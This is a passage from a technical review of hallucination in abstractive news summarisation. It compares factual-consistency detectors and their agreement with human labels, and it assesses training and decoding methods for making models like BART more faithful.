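2. The program creates unfaithful claims by adding or removing "not", or by swapping a pronoun, number or name. "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday".
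3. It repeats or deletes a few words at random, so that FactCC learns to tolerate clumsy wording.
4. BERT learns to label each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the whole article.

With about a million such examples, balanced accuracy rose to 74.2%. But the replacement names in step 2 always come from the same article, so FactCC is never trained on a name from outside it and could easily miss "Science".

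Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, showed that ordinary entailment classifiers do much better when they compare sentences instead of whole texts. In one example, a classifier that read an article and its three-sentence summary whole gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the article did not support the third sentence. Comparing every pair of sentences exposed the error:

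| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS, the simpler of two versions, takes the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67 here. SummaC-Conv sorts all the values in a column into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin, so one extreme value has less effect on the score.

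BART's coral summary is a single sentence, so SummaC-ZS would score it by the one article sentence that supports it best. No sentence in the article mentions a journal, so the score should be low. It would probably be low even without the mention of a journal, because the rest of the summary combines several sentences about fish, algae and bacteria. SummaC-ZS would therefore reject the summary, but it might also reject a corrected version.

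### Questions and answers

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, check a summary by turning it into questions:

1. The program masks a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and keeps it as the expected answer.
2. A version of BART, fine-tuned for this purpose, writes a question about the masked phrase.
3. A model based on BERT answers the question from the article.
4. The program measures the overlap in words between the two answers and averages it over all the questions.

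One summary said that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a match. The program checked this with a question about who could return along with Reid. The answer based on the article was "Ross Wallace", not Marney, which revealed the error.

*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020) describes how QAGS generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the article, and compares the answers. QuestEval also generates questions from the article and tries to answer them from the summary. QAFactEval generates questions only from the summary, as QAGS does, but uses better components.

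The coral article has no answer to a question about the journal, so these detectors should detect a mismatch if they generate that question. This may lower the total score only slightly. If four other questions, such as ones about Fiji or the reefs, have matching answers, FEQA's score is still 0.8. QuestEval's score would also fall because the summary omits the bacterium, although this omission is not an error.

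Each step can also fail. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that 94% were mostly grammatical and correct, but the question-answering model behaved correctly on only 78%.

### Grammatical relations

DAE, which Goyal and Durrett developed, breaks a summary into dependency arcs, the grammatical links between pairs of words. For each arc a in a summary s, a classifier estimates the probability that the article x supports it, and the score is the average:

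DAE(s, x) = (1 / number of arcs) × Σₐ P(x supports a)

The arcs that connect "study", "journal" and "Science" have no support, so DAE could detect the claim and show where it is. In a long sentence, DAE could still miss the claim because it averages the arc scores. Tang and colleagues tested a version of DAE trained on the XSum annotations of Maynez and colleagues, which contain many such added details.

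Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, extract subject-verb-object relations and combine several counts into an index. On a mix of XSum and a similar dataset, BART scored 0.72, T5 and PEGASUS both scored 0.70, and the reference summaries scored 0.92. The index is a poor measure of faithfulness because it compares a summary with the reference as well as the article. A summary loses points for a relation that the article supports but the reference omits, and gains points for one that appears in the reference even if the article lacks it. This gives the reference summaries an advantage, even though most of those in XSum contain hallucinations.

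### Likelihood under a model

*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) rates a summary by the log probability that BART assigns to it given the article. Fine-tuning raises this same quantity for reference summaries.

This detector would probably miss "Science". *Science* is one of the most likely names to follow "according to a study in the journal", whatever the article contains. BART wrote it because it gave the name a high probability, and a similar model would probably do the same. EntFA, the classifier that separates true additions from false ones, also depends on the probabilities BART assigns.

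On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries by an older system, BARTScore had a correlation of 0.735 with human judgements of faithfulness. On 239 XSum summaries by BART, the correlation was 0.184. Some of the fall may be because BARTScore uses BART to judge BART's own output. That doesn't explain all of it, because the correlation for QAGS also fell, from 0.545 to 0.175, on the same two sets of summaries.

### Prompted language models

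The simplest way to detect errors is to ask a large language model. One prompt that Tang and colleagues tested with an early version of ChatGPT defines consistency as "all information in the summary is supported by the article" and asks for a yes or no. Other prompts ask for an explanation first, a score from 0 to 100 or a number of stars. A model should reject "Science" if it follows the definition, but may accept it if it relies on plausibility.

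### How closely the scores follow human judgement

Maynez and colleagues compared several scores with their annotators' labels for XSum summaries. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 |
| BERTScore, which compares meanings with the reference summary | 0.190 |
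| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.162 |
| Question answering | 0.044 |

Even the entailment classifier was lenient. It found that 41.8% of BERTS2S's summaries followed from their articles, while the annotators found only 26.9% faithful.

Maynez and colleagues suggest three reasons why question answering failed. First, the question-generation model was trained on human-written text but had to work with model output here. Second, it may copy a summary's hallucination into the question. Third, matching answers are weak evidence of faithfulness when the whole summary is one sentence. In one summary with hallucinations, the "Star Wars actor James Davis" said he was "locked in a caravan". The generated question was who had said this, and the article gave the expected answer, "Davis". The hallucinations went undetected because the question did not test the rest of the sentence.

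The program also produced only 725 questions for BERTS2S's 500 summaries, or about one and a half each, so it left many details unchecked. It might not have produced a question about "Science" in the coral summary either.

Durmus and colleagues found the opposite ranking. FEQA's linear (Pearson) correlation with human judgement was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, while entailment stayed close to zero on both. But the two papers tested different programs. Durmus and colleagues used an older, pre-BERT entailment model, and FEQA generates questions about every name and noun phrase it identifies. Laban and colleagues later found that SummaC-ZS scored 56.9% with another pre-BERT entailment model and 72.1% with a large Transformer. The conflicting rankings therefore seem to apply to the particular implementations tested, not to entailment and question-based methods in general.

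A summariser can get a nearly perfect score from most of these detectors by copying the article's first sentence. The article entails the copy, questions about it get the same answers from both texts, and all its grammatical relations appear in the article. The high score is correct because the copy is faithful, but the copy may be a poor summary, as the low ROUGE scores of such copies on XSum suggest. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE that compares the summary with a reference. QuestEval offers some protection because it also uses questions from the article to check what the summary leaves out.

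### Old summaries and new ones

Many early tests of detectors used summaries by systems that BART had already replaced. Tang and colleagues combined nine annotated datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact to find out whether using these older summaries made detectors look better than they were. The labels come from Maynez and colleagues; Pagnoni and colleagues; Cao and Wang; Goyal and Durrett; Fabbri and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Cao, Dong and Cheung; Kryściński and colleagues; and the QAGS paper.

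Tang and colleagues then sorted the summaries into three groups by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest group comes mostly from systems that predate the Transformer, such as the pointer-generator network. The middle group includes summaries from BERTSum, BERTS2S and GPT-2, and the newest group comes from BART, PEGASUS and T5. The oldest systems wrote 73% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, so readers can learn little about BART from a single overall score.

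Most detectors produce a number, and somebody has to choose the cut-off between faithful and unfaithful. The first three columns of balanced accuracies below use a separate cut-off for each dataset and group. The last two use one cut-off per detector, which is closer to how a person would use it:

| | CNN/DailyMail, oldest | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, newest | CNN/DailyMail, newest, one cut-off | XSum, newest, one cut-off |
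|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT, explanation first | 66.7 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
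| ChatGPT, stars | 71.2 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 57.8 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the five trained detectors scored an average of ten points lower on summaries from the newest systems than on those from the oldest, and QAFactEval scored almost 19 points lower. Tang and colleagues attribute this to older systems making obvious mistakes, such as repetition, that are easier to find. Scores did not generally drop on XSum. With one cut-off, QuestEval scored highest on CNN/DailyMail and DAE scored highest on XSum, both at 70.2%.

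Suppose a detector correctly classifies 70% of faithful summaries and 70% of unfaithful ones. If 10 out of 100 summaries are unfaithful, it catches 7 of them but wrongly rejects 27 faithful ones, so about four in five of its warnings are false. If 67 out of 100 are unfaithful, as for BART on XSum, most of its warnings are right, but 20 of the 43 summaries it accepts contain errors.

Tang and colleagues also measured how often the detectors caught particular kinds of error. "Science" would count as an extrinsic noun phrase, a thing or name that the source does not support. On XSum, the trained detectors caught between 41% (QuestEval) and 65% (SummaC-Conv) of summaries with only this kind of error. The comparison left out DAE because it had trained on some of these summaries. ChatGPT caught 74% with a yes-or-no prompt and 77% with a prompt that had it explain its reasoning first. However, the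 second prompt's balanced accuracy on the oldest XSum systems was only 50.1%, so it probably rejected most of the faithful summaries too. Systems older than BART wrote 92% of the XSum summaries in this test.

A much simpler program can do nearly as well on this kind of error. Laban and colleagues tested one that looks for names in the summary that are missing from the article. On the XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, it scored 63.3%, second of eight detectors, behind SummaC-Conv (66.4%). It would catch "Science" if it recognised the journal as a name. On other datasets it did little better than guessing, because summaries that copy heavily from the article contain few names that aren't in it. It processed 55,900 documents a minute on one graphics card, compared with 433 for SummaC-Conv and 23 for QuestEval.

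### Detectors since 2024

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small detector trained, like FactCC, on artificial examples, but with GPT-4 writing the errors. The examples train it to check every fact in a claim and to recognise when a claim combines several sentences. The coral summary presents both difficulties, so MiniCheck is more likely than most detectors to reject it for the right reason. The largest version has 770 million parameters, somewhat more than PEGASUS, and matches GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. The paper also combined recent datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking the output of large language models against source documents in summarisation and other tasks.

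The gains on BART-era summaries are modest. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) reports that MiniCheck scored 69.9% on CNN/DailyMail and 74.3% on XSum. The paper used 558 summaries from each dataset, which fits the size of AggreFact's test sets for BART, PEGASUS and T5. MiniCheck's CNN/DailyMail score is slightly below QuestEval's 70.2%, and its XSum score is about four points above DAE's.

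Onyshchuk and colleagues were mainly interested in a different approach, which needs no labelled examples. It looks inside the model at cross-attention, the weights that the decoder gives to the source tokens as it writes. Their basic score is the Wasserstein distance between these weights and an even spread, meaning the least work needed to turn one into the other. With four source tokens, an even spread gives each a weight of 0.25. If all the weight is on the first token, evening it out means moving 0.25 by one place, 0.25 by two and 0.25 by three, a distance of 1.5. (The published scores are on a smaller scale.)

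The method works well for some translation errors. In 3,414 German-to-English translations, the decoder's attention was more concentrated in hallucinated translations than in correct ones (0.296 against 0.249) and moved less from word to word. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.937 for translations fully detached from the source and 0.629 for those only partly detached. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct translation, so guessing would score 0.5.

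On summaries, the same method with T5 reached a balanced accuracy of only 57.2% on CNN/DailyMail and 57.6% on XSum. Even these figures are too high, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the cut-off on the test data. A classifier they trained on attention patterns from CNN/DailyMail scored 44.2% on XSum, which is worse than guessing.

Their explanation is that a translation model that hallucinates badly stops attending to the source, while a summariser can attend to the right words and still misuse them. When BART wrote "Science", its attention may well have been on the article's description of the research. The attention pattern would then look normal, and the detector would miss the claim.

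This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. AggreFact's summaries come from several models, so T5's attention often shows how T5 processes another model's sentence, not what happened when that model wrote it. Onyshchuk and colleagues also first describe the warning sign as widely spread attention, but their translation results show the opposite.

### How far people agree

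A detector's accuracy is measured against human labels, and people often disagree about them. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels from crowd workers, found the agreement too low, and labelled the test sentences themselves. In a later experiment with 100 of these sentences, the workers' agreement was only κ = 0.16. When a version of FactCC highlighted the relevant passages, agreement rose to 0.25 and the workers were 21% faster. Agreement in the QAGS dataset was 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. Trained annotators agree more, and those used by Maynez and colleagues reached 0.67 to 0.73.

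While removing duplicates from AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two datasets. For 98 of them, the two datasets were FRANK and the collection of Maynez and colleagues. FRANK took 1,000 summaries from that collection, so the labels conflicted on about one in ten, as they would if each dataset mislabelled about 5% of the summaries. Tang and colleagues corrected the 100 by hand, but most summaries in AggreFact have labels from only one dataset.

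Wrong labels do the most damage where real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random, and 10 out of 100 summaries are unfaithful. About 9.5 of those have the right label, but 4.5 faithful summaries are also labelled unfaithful. A perfect detector would then agree with only 68% of the "unfaithful" labels and 99% of the "faithful" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

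| Share of summaries that are unfaithful | Score of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in AggreFact's newest CNN/DailyMail summaries | 84% |
| 26.5%, as for the pointer-generator network on CNN/DailyMail | 93% |
| 67%, as for BART on XSum | 94% |

Real labelling mistakes are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that some of the ten-point drop on CNN/DailyMail may come from the labels, because newer systems make fewer real errors, so mislabelled summaries affect the score more. On XSum, where errors are common, imperfect labels explain much less of the gap between MiniCheck's 74% and a perfect score.

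## Which methods reduce the errors, and at what cost?

The easiest way to make summaries more faithful is to have them copy more of the article. An article's first sentence is almost always faithful to the article, but extracting it doesn't require BART. A method is only useful for abstractive summarisation if it reduces errors by more than the extra copying would, and the evidence for this is weak for several well-known methods.

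### More faithful, or only more copied?

Two years before their study of names and nationalities, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues used two datasets for the test in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021). These were Gigaword, where a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and Wikihow, which pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries. They avoided XSum because so many of its reference summaries contain hallucinations, and CNN/DailyMail because its references copy so much from the articles.

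They sorted each training set into four equal groups by coverage, the share of a summary's words that come from the source, and fine-tuned a separate BART on each group. None of the four models had any special training in faithfulness. Three crowd workers then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. These are the Gigaword results:

| BART fine-tuned on | Coverage | "Faithful" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
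| The quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| The next quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| The next quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| The quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |

Durmus and colleagues had already observed that errors become more frequent as models write more abstractive sentences. The four models turn this pattern into a standard of comparison, because they show how faithful BART becomes through copying alone. Straight lines between the four points give an expected score for any level of coverage. At a coverage of 79.6%, for example, the expected score is

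86.7 + (89.2 − 86.7) × (79.6 − 73.6) / (86.9 − 73.6) ≈ 87.8%

Ladhak and colleagues applied the test to two existing training methods and one of their own. Loss truncation ignores the training examples with the highest loss. The other existing method trains BART only on the words of each reference that the detector DAE accepts.

| | Coverage | "Faithful" verdicts | Expected from copying | Difference |
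|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation earns almost four points more "faithful" verdicts than ordinary BART. But a BART trained on references that copy more would do about as well, so Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying. This is slightly harsh, because ordinary BART falls well below the expected score and both methods close most of that gap. With only 200 articles, a shortfall of about one point could easily be chance.

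Ladhak and colleagues devised the selector. Each of the four models writes a summary, a version of FactCC trained on the workers' verdicts accepts or rejects it, and the selector keeps the accepted summary that copies least. On both datasets, the selected summaries were more faithful than their level of copying would predict. When Ladhak and colleagues replaced FactCC with the workers' own verdicts, the share of "faithful" verdicts rose to 98.0% at a coverage of only 63.6%. For nearly every article, therefore, at least one of BART's four versions had written a faithful and well-rephrased summary, and the difficulty was in selecting it.

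Ladhak and colleagues also found that three detectors (an entailment classifier, FactCC and DAE) gave higher scores to models that copied more. An improvement measured only by a detector may therefore be partly an increase in copying.

### Removing bad references

Training on unsupported reference summaries rewards a model for guessing, so one remedy is to delete them from the training data. Guo and colleagues used a moderate filter that kept over half of XSum and barely lowered ROUGE. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tried a much stricter one, keeping the quarter of XSum's training pairs in which the names in the summary best matched those in the article, and BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 45.7 to 41.7.

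Entity recall, the share of the reference's entities that also appear in the model's summary, fell from 53.7% to 42.6%. Part of this loss is intended, because many entities in XSum's references do not appear in the articles, and a model that stops generating them will have lower recall. But the filter also removed three-quarters of the examples BART could learn to summarise from.

Loss truncation makes a similar selection during training, without a detector. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the input. One input sentence reports that Microsoft is finally unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that this happens on Thursday. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of those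 with a loss above 40. Their method uses high loss as a warning sign:

1. Train the model normally for a while. At the start, the loss is high for good and bad references alike.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the value q that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
3. In each new batch, set the loss of every example above q to zero, so that it has no effect on the parameters.

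If c is 0.4 and five examples have losses of 12, 18, 21, 35 and 44, the model learns only from the first three.

Kang and Hashimoto also give a theoretical reason for doing this. The ordinary loss has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model gives any reference a probability of zero, so a few odd references can have a large influence. They would rather minimise the total variation distance (TV), which depends on how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's text from human text. A small fraction of bad data can change it only slightly, but it is hard to minimise directly. They proved that

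TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_c ‖ p_model) + 2c + c²

where p_c is the human text after removing a fraction c, and KL is the model's extra loss on what remains compared with a perfect model. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the human text perfectly and cannot produce the other 10%. Its ordinary loss is infinite. With c = 0.1, the KL term is zero and the formula guarantees a distance of at most √0.21, or 0.46. (The true distance is 0.1.)

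In Kang and Hashimoto's evaluation, the resulting model's headlines were rated as accurate as the human-written ones. That is a modest standard if a third of the human headlines add new facts.

### Removing bad words

A reference summary with an invented first name may be accurate otherwise, so discarding all of it wastes the accurate part. Discarding the references with the highest average loss can also remove the wrong ones. Suppose a reference has 16 supported tokens with a loss of 0.5 each and four unsupported tokens with a loss of 5 each. Its average loss is 1.4. A faithful reference in unusual wording, with a loss of 1.5 on every token, would be dropped first.

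Goyal and colleagues therefore applied the cut-off to single tokens. If ℓₜ is the loss of token t, the loss for a summary becomes

L = Σₜ mₜ ℓₜ, where mₜ = 1 if ℓₜ < q and 0 otherwise

One study trained BART on XSum for 5,000 ordinary steps, then for 5,000 more that left out the half of the tokens with the highest losses. In the reference summary about the rugby player Jack Lam, this excluded "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018" but kept the "er" of "flanker".

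A detector found fewer faulty sentences in the resulting summaries, while ROUGE and the amount of copying stayed about the same. Dropping whole examples brought no improvement in the same test. This is the kind of result needed to pass Ladhak and colleagues' test, but Goyal and colleagues show the gain only in a chart and did not have people check it. The cut-off is also imprecise, because hallucinations certainly do not make up half of all tokens.

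When Goyal and colleagues instead removed the tokens with the lowest losses, which are mostly copied, BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries rephrased almost as much as the references did.

### Training against wrong summaries

Contrastive training adds examples of what not to write. For CLIFF, Cao and Wang made the wrong examples by editing reference summaries and by collecting faulty output from models. A typical contrastive loss is

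L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the network's internal representations of two faithful summaries, and each s⁻ is the similarity between a faithful summary and a corrupted one. If s⁺ is 0.8 and there is one corrupted summary with an s⁻ of 0.6, the loss is 0.60. If training pushes the corrupted summary away until s⁻ is −0.2, the loss falls to 0.31. The model adds this to its ordinary loss, so it still learns to write the reference summaries.

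Cao and Wang report that CLIFF consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with, in both automatic scores and human ratings. Cheang and colleagues separately tested whether CLIFF reduced outdated information in PEGASUS's summaries. They found fewer cases in summaries of BBC articles but slightly more in summaries of CNN articles.

Choubey and colleagues use good and bad references in another way. They start with an ordinary fine-tuned BART and make two copies. One, the "expert", trains further on the cleanest references, and the other, the "anti-expert", on the worst. They then combine the three sets of parameters:

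θ = θ_base + α (θ_expert − θ_anti-expert)

If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the expert and 0.46 in the anti-expert, an α of 0.2 changes it to 0.514 and an α of 1 to 0.57. Choubey and colleagues raised α in steps of 0.2 and stopped before ROUGE-1 or entity recall fell by more than 1%. In the version below, they used DAE to choose the clean references and the share of entities found in the article to identify the bad ones.

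| XSum | Ordinary BART | CaPE | CaPE with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which DAE found no error | 34.8% | 40.6% | 48.8% |
| Entities that appear in the article | 63.8% | 68.2% | 74.3% |
| Entity recall | 53.7% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 45.1 | 43.6 |

The method adds about 7% to training time on XSum but no time to generating summaries, since the result is a single network. Averaging BART with two copies trained on random subsets did not help, so the choice of references matters. The expert alone produced summaries without a DAE error 41.4% of the time and had a ROUGE-1 of 44.8. The clean references may therefore account for most of the gain in faithfulness at the lower setting of α, while the combination preserves more of the ROUGE score.

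Human annotators saw much less difference. In a comparison of 100 summaries from each dataset, they found CaPE more faithful than ordinary BART on 19 XSum articles and less faithful on 14. On CNN/DailyMail, they found it more faithful on six and less faithful on two. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

### Learning from imperfect detectors

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, use no reference summaries in this stage of training. The model writes two similar summaries of each article, such as the two best results of beam search. Two detectors then score them. SummaC-Conv measures entailment, and SBERTScore measures how closely each summary sentence resembles the most similar sentence in the article. If the detectors score different summaries higher, the program discards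 the pair, which happened to 29% of BART's pairs on XSum.

The remaining pairs train the model through direct preference optimisation. For a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the standard loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where P₀ is the model before this training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start P equals P₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the preferred summary becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, and β is 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

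Ye and colleagues tested the results with AlignScore, another entailment-based detector. They also had ChatGPT compare summaries from before and after the training for 500 articles:

| XSum | Parameters | AlignScore | ROUGE-L | ChatGPT preferred the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 406 million | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
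| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 7 billion | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

BART gained the most and reached the level of the much larger Llama and DeepSeek models. Requiring the detectors to agree was important. Training BART with SummaC-Conv as the only detector gave an AlignScore of 79.7, and using both detectors but keeping the cases where they disagreed gave 78.5.

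The reported gain in BART's faithfulness may be overstated. SBERTScore gives its highest score to a sentence copied from the article, so this training directly rewards copying, and Ye and colleagues do not report coverage. No people judged the summaries, and ChatGPT often preferred the old ones because they were more detailed. Ye and colleagues suggest that the new ones avoid errors partly by saying less.

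### Intervening when the model is uncertain

Some methods change only how the trained model generates text. Even the choice among standard decoding methods has a large effect. In Ye and colleagues' tests on XSum, BART had an AlignScore of 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 when it sampled each token according to its probability.

*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* looks for the moment when a hallucination begins. It measures uncertainty about the next token with entropy:

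H = − Σᵥ P(v | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) log P(v | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where v runs over the vocabulary. On XSum references annotated by people, BART's entropy averaged 2.4 at supported tokens and 3.1 at the first token of a hallucination. With natural logarithms, this is like choosing among 11 equally likely tokens and among 23. The paper's text and appendix disagree about which figures belong to BART and which to a Transformer without pretraining, but both models were more uncertain where a hallucination began. Later tokens in the same hallucination showed little or no increase, which fits the case of "flanker", where only the first part is hard to predict.

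The proposed explanation is that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in its training data. The method therefore lowers the relative score of such words. It uses a separate language model that receives the summary so far but not the article, and scores each possible next token v as

score(v) = log P(v | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) − λ log P(v | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) if H ≥ τ

When H is below the threshold τ, the score is just the first term. For BART, λ was 0.66 and τ was 3.6.

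In one XSum article, a driver who admitted drinking several beers had killed an off-duty police community support officer. BART's ordinary summary begins "A man has been jailed", and with the new scores it begins "A drink-driver has been jailed". The probabilities below are invented to show how this could happen after the word "A":

| | P with the article | P without the article | Ordinary score | New score |
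|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.00 | −3.00 + 0.66 × 3.22 = −0.87 |
| drink | 0.03 | 0.001 | −3.51 | −3.51 + 0.66 × 6.91 = 1.05 |

The formula also favours words simply because they are rare. A token with a probability of only 0.0005 with the article and 0.000001 without it would score 1.52 and beat both. This is a good reason to use the formula sparingly. Using it at every step lowered ROUGE-L by about 3%, compared with 1% when using it only above the threshold.

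Uncertainty is a useful warning sign of hallucination, but this method did not make BART noticeably more faithful. ROUGE-L stayed at 37.2, one faithfulness score rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. There was no human evaluation. If the entropies in the paper's text are right, the threshold of 3.6 is well above BART's average at the start of a hallucination, so the method probably misses many hallucinations.

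### Choosing among several summaries

Another approach is to generate several summaries and keep the best. Maynez and colleagues tried this with the four systems whose XSum summaries they had annotated. For each article, an entailment classifier picked the summary that the article was most likely to entail. Human annotators had judged 31.5% of the selected summaries faithful, a small gain over the 26.9% for BERTS2S, the best single system, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Training the classifier further on the annotations raised the faithful share only to 31.7%, but ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.3.

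Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, add a comparison among the summaries themselves. Their method, ConSUM, uses minimum Bayes risk decoding, which selects the candidate that agrees best with a sample of the model's other output. For a candidate y and m sampled summaries r₁ to rₘ, the agreement is

S(y) = (1/m) Σⱼ u(y, rⱼ)

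where u is an entailment-based score. Suppose BART writes one coral summary that mentions the journal *Science* and one that does not, and samples three more for comparison. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 for the first summary and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the second, the averages are 0.47 and 0.80, and the second wins. But if most of the samples also mentioned *Science*, the error would survive. Agreement removes a model's occasional mistakes, not its habitual ones.

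ConSUM gives this average a weight of 75% and combines it with the score from a detector that checks each candidate against the article. It compares each of 16 candidates with 64 samples, which takes 1,024 comparisons per article.

The benefit of reranking with ConSUM depends on how the candidate summaries are generated. Averaged over BART, PEGASUS and T5 on CNN/DailyMail, ConSUM raised the score from FIZZ, a separate detector, from 39.4 to 52.4 when the candidates came from random sampling. With a varied form of beam search, the summaries already scored 68.4 without ConSUM, and ConSUM lowered this to 65.9. On XSum, it also lowered the ROUGE-L of the beam-search summaries from 34.6 to 30.2. Switching from sampling to beam search can therefore improve the FIZZ score more than reranking the samples does.

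Soetedjo and colleagues also had people rate BART's summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a five-point scale. ConSUM averaged 4.87 for faithfulness, compared with 4.79 for BART's ordinary output. Two other versions of the method scored slightly below ordinary BART, at 4.77 and 4.74. They did not include XSum in the human evaluation, although there was more room for improvement there.

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, choose sentences instead of whole summaries. The program splits several generated summaries into sentences and gives each one a value uᵢ based on its relevance and faithfulness. It then looks for the set A of at most B sentences with the highest

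F(A) = Σ uᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over pairs of chosen sentences and Rᵢⱼ measures how much a pair repeats itself. Suppose three sentences have values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6, the first two have an overlap of 0.8, and the other pairs have an overlap of 0.1. With α = 1 and room for two sentences, the first two together score 0.95, while the first and third score 1.4. The program would choose the first and third and put them in the order of the matching passages in the article.

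Wang and colleagues mainly used a variant that measures variety with a determinant. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised BART's MiniCheck score from 95.0 to 97.7 but lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.1 to 39.2. The version with the formula above did almost as well on MiniCheck (97.6) and lowered ROUGE-1 less, to 41.0. The MiniCheck gain was much larger on Multi-News, where PRIMERA's score rose from 63.1 to 85.4 while ROUGE-1 fell from 41.1 to 36.7.

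The human evaluation is more encouraging than those of CaPE and ConSUM. Annotators compared 50 pairs of BART summaries and preferred the new version in 32 cases and the ordinary one in 12. Across these pairs and 50 from a Llama model, the average faithfulness rating rose from 4.03 to 4.47. Only one person judged each pair, so agreement between annotators cannot be checked. Coherence fell slightly, from 4.42 to 4.36. Sentences taken from different summaries may not fit together, and a program that scores each sentence separately cannot detect a pronoun whose antecedent is missing.

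### Correcting the finished summary

A second model can also correct a summary after BART has written it. Choubey and colleagues tested a corrector that masks every entity in the summary and has another BART fill the gaps from the article. On XSum, the share of summaries without a DAE error fell from 34.8% to 33.7%, probably because the corrector had learned from reference summaries containing entities that weren't in the article. Training it only on references whose entities all appear in the article raised the share to 40.1%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 45.3 to 43.8 and entity recall from 53.7% to 45.7%.

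A third corrector, which replaces entities with others of the same type from the article and ranks the results, reached 36.0%. None of the three helped on CNN/DailyMail, and each doubled the time needed to produce a summary. Replacing entities also does not correct a wrong verb or a false connection.

### Training and testing with similar detectors

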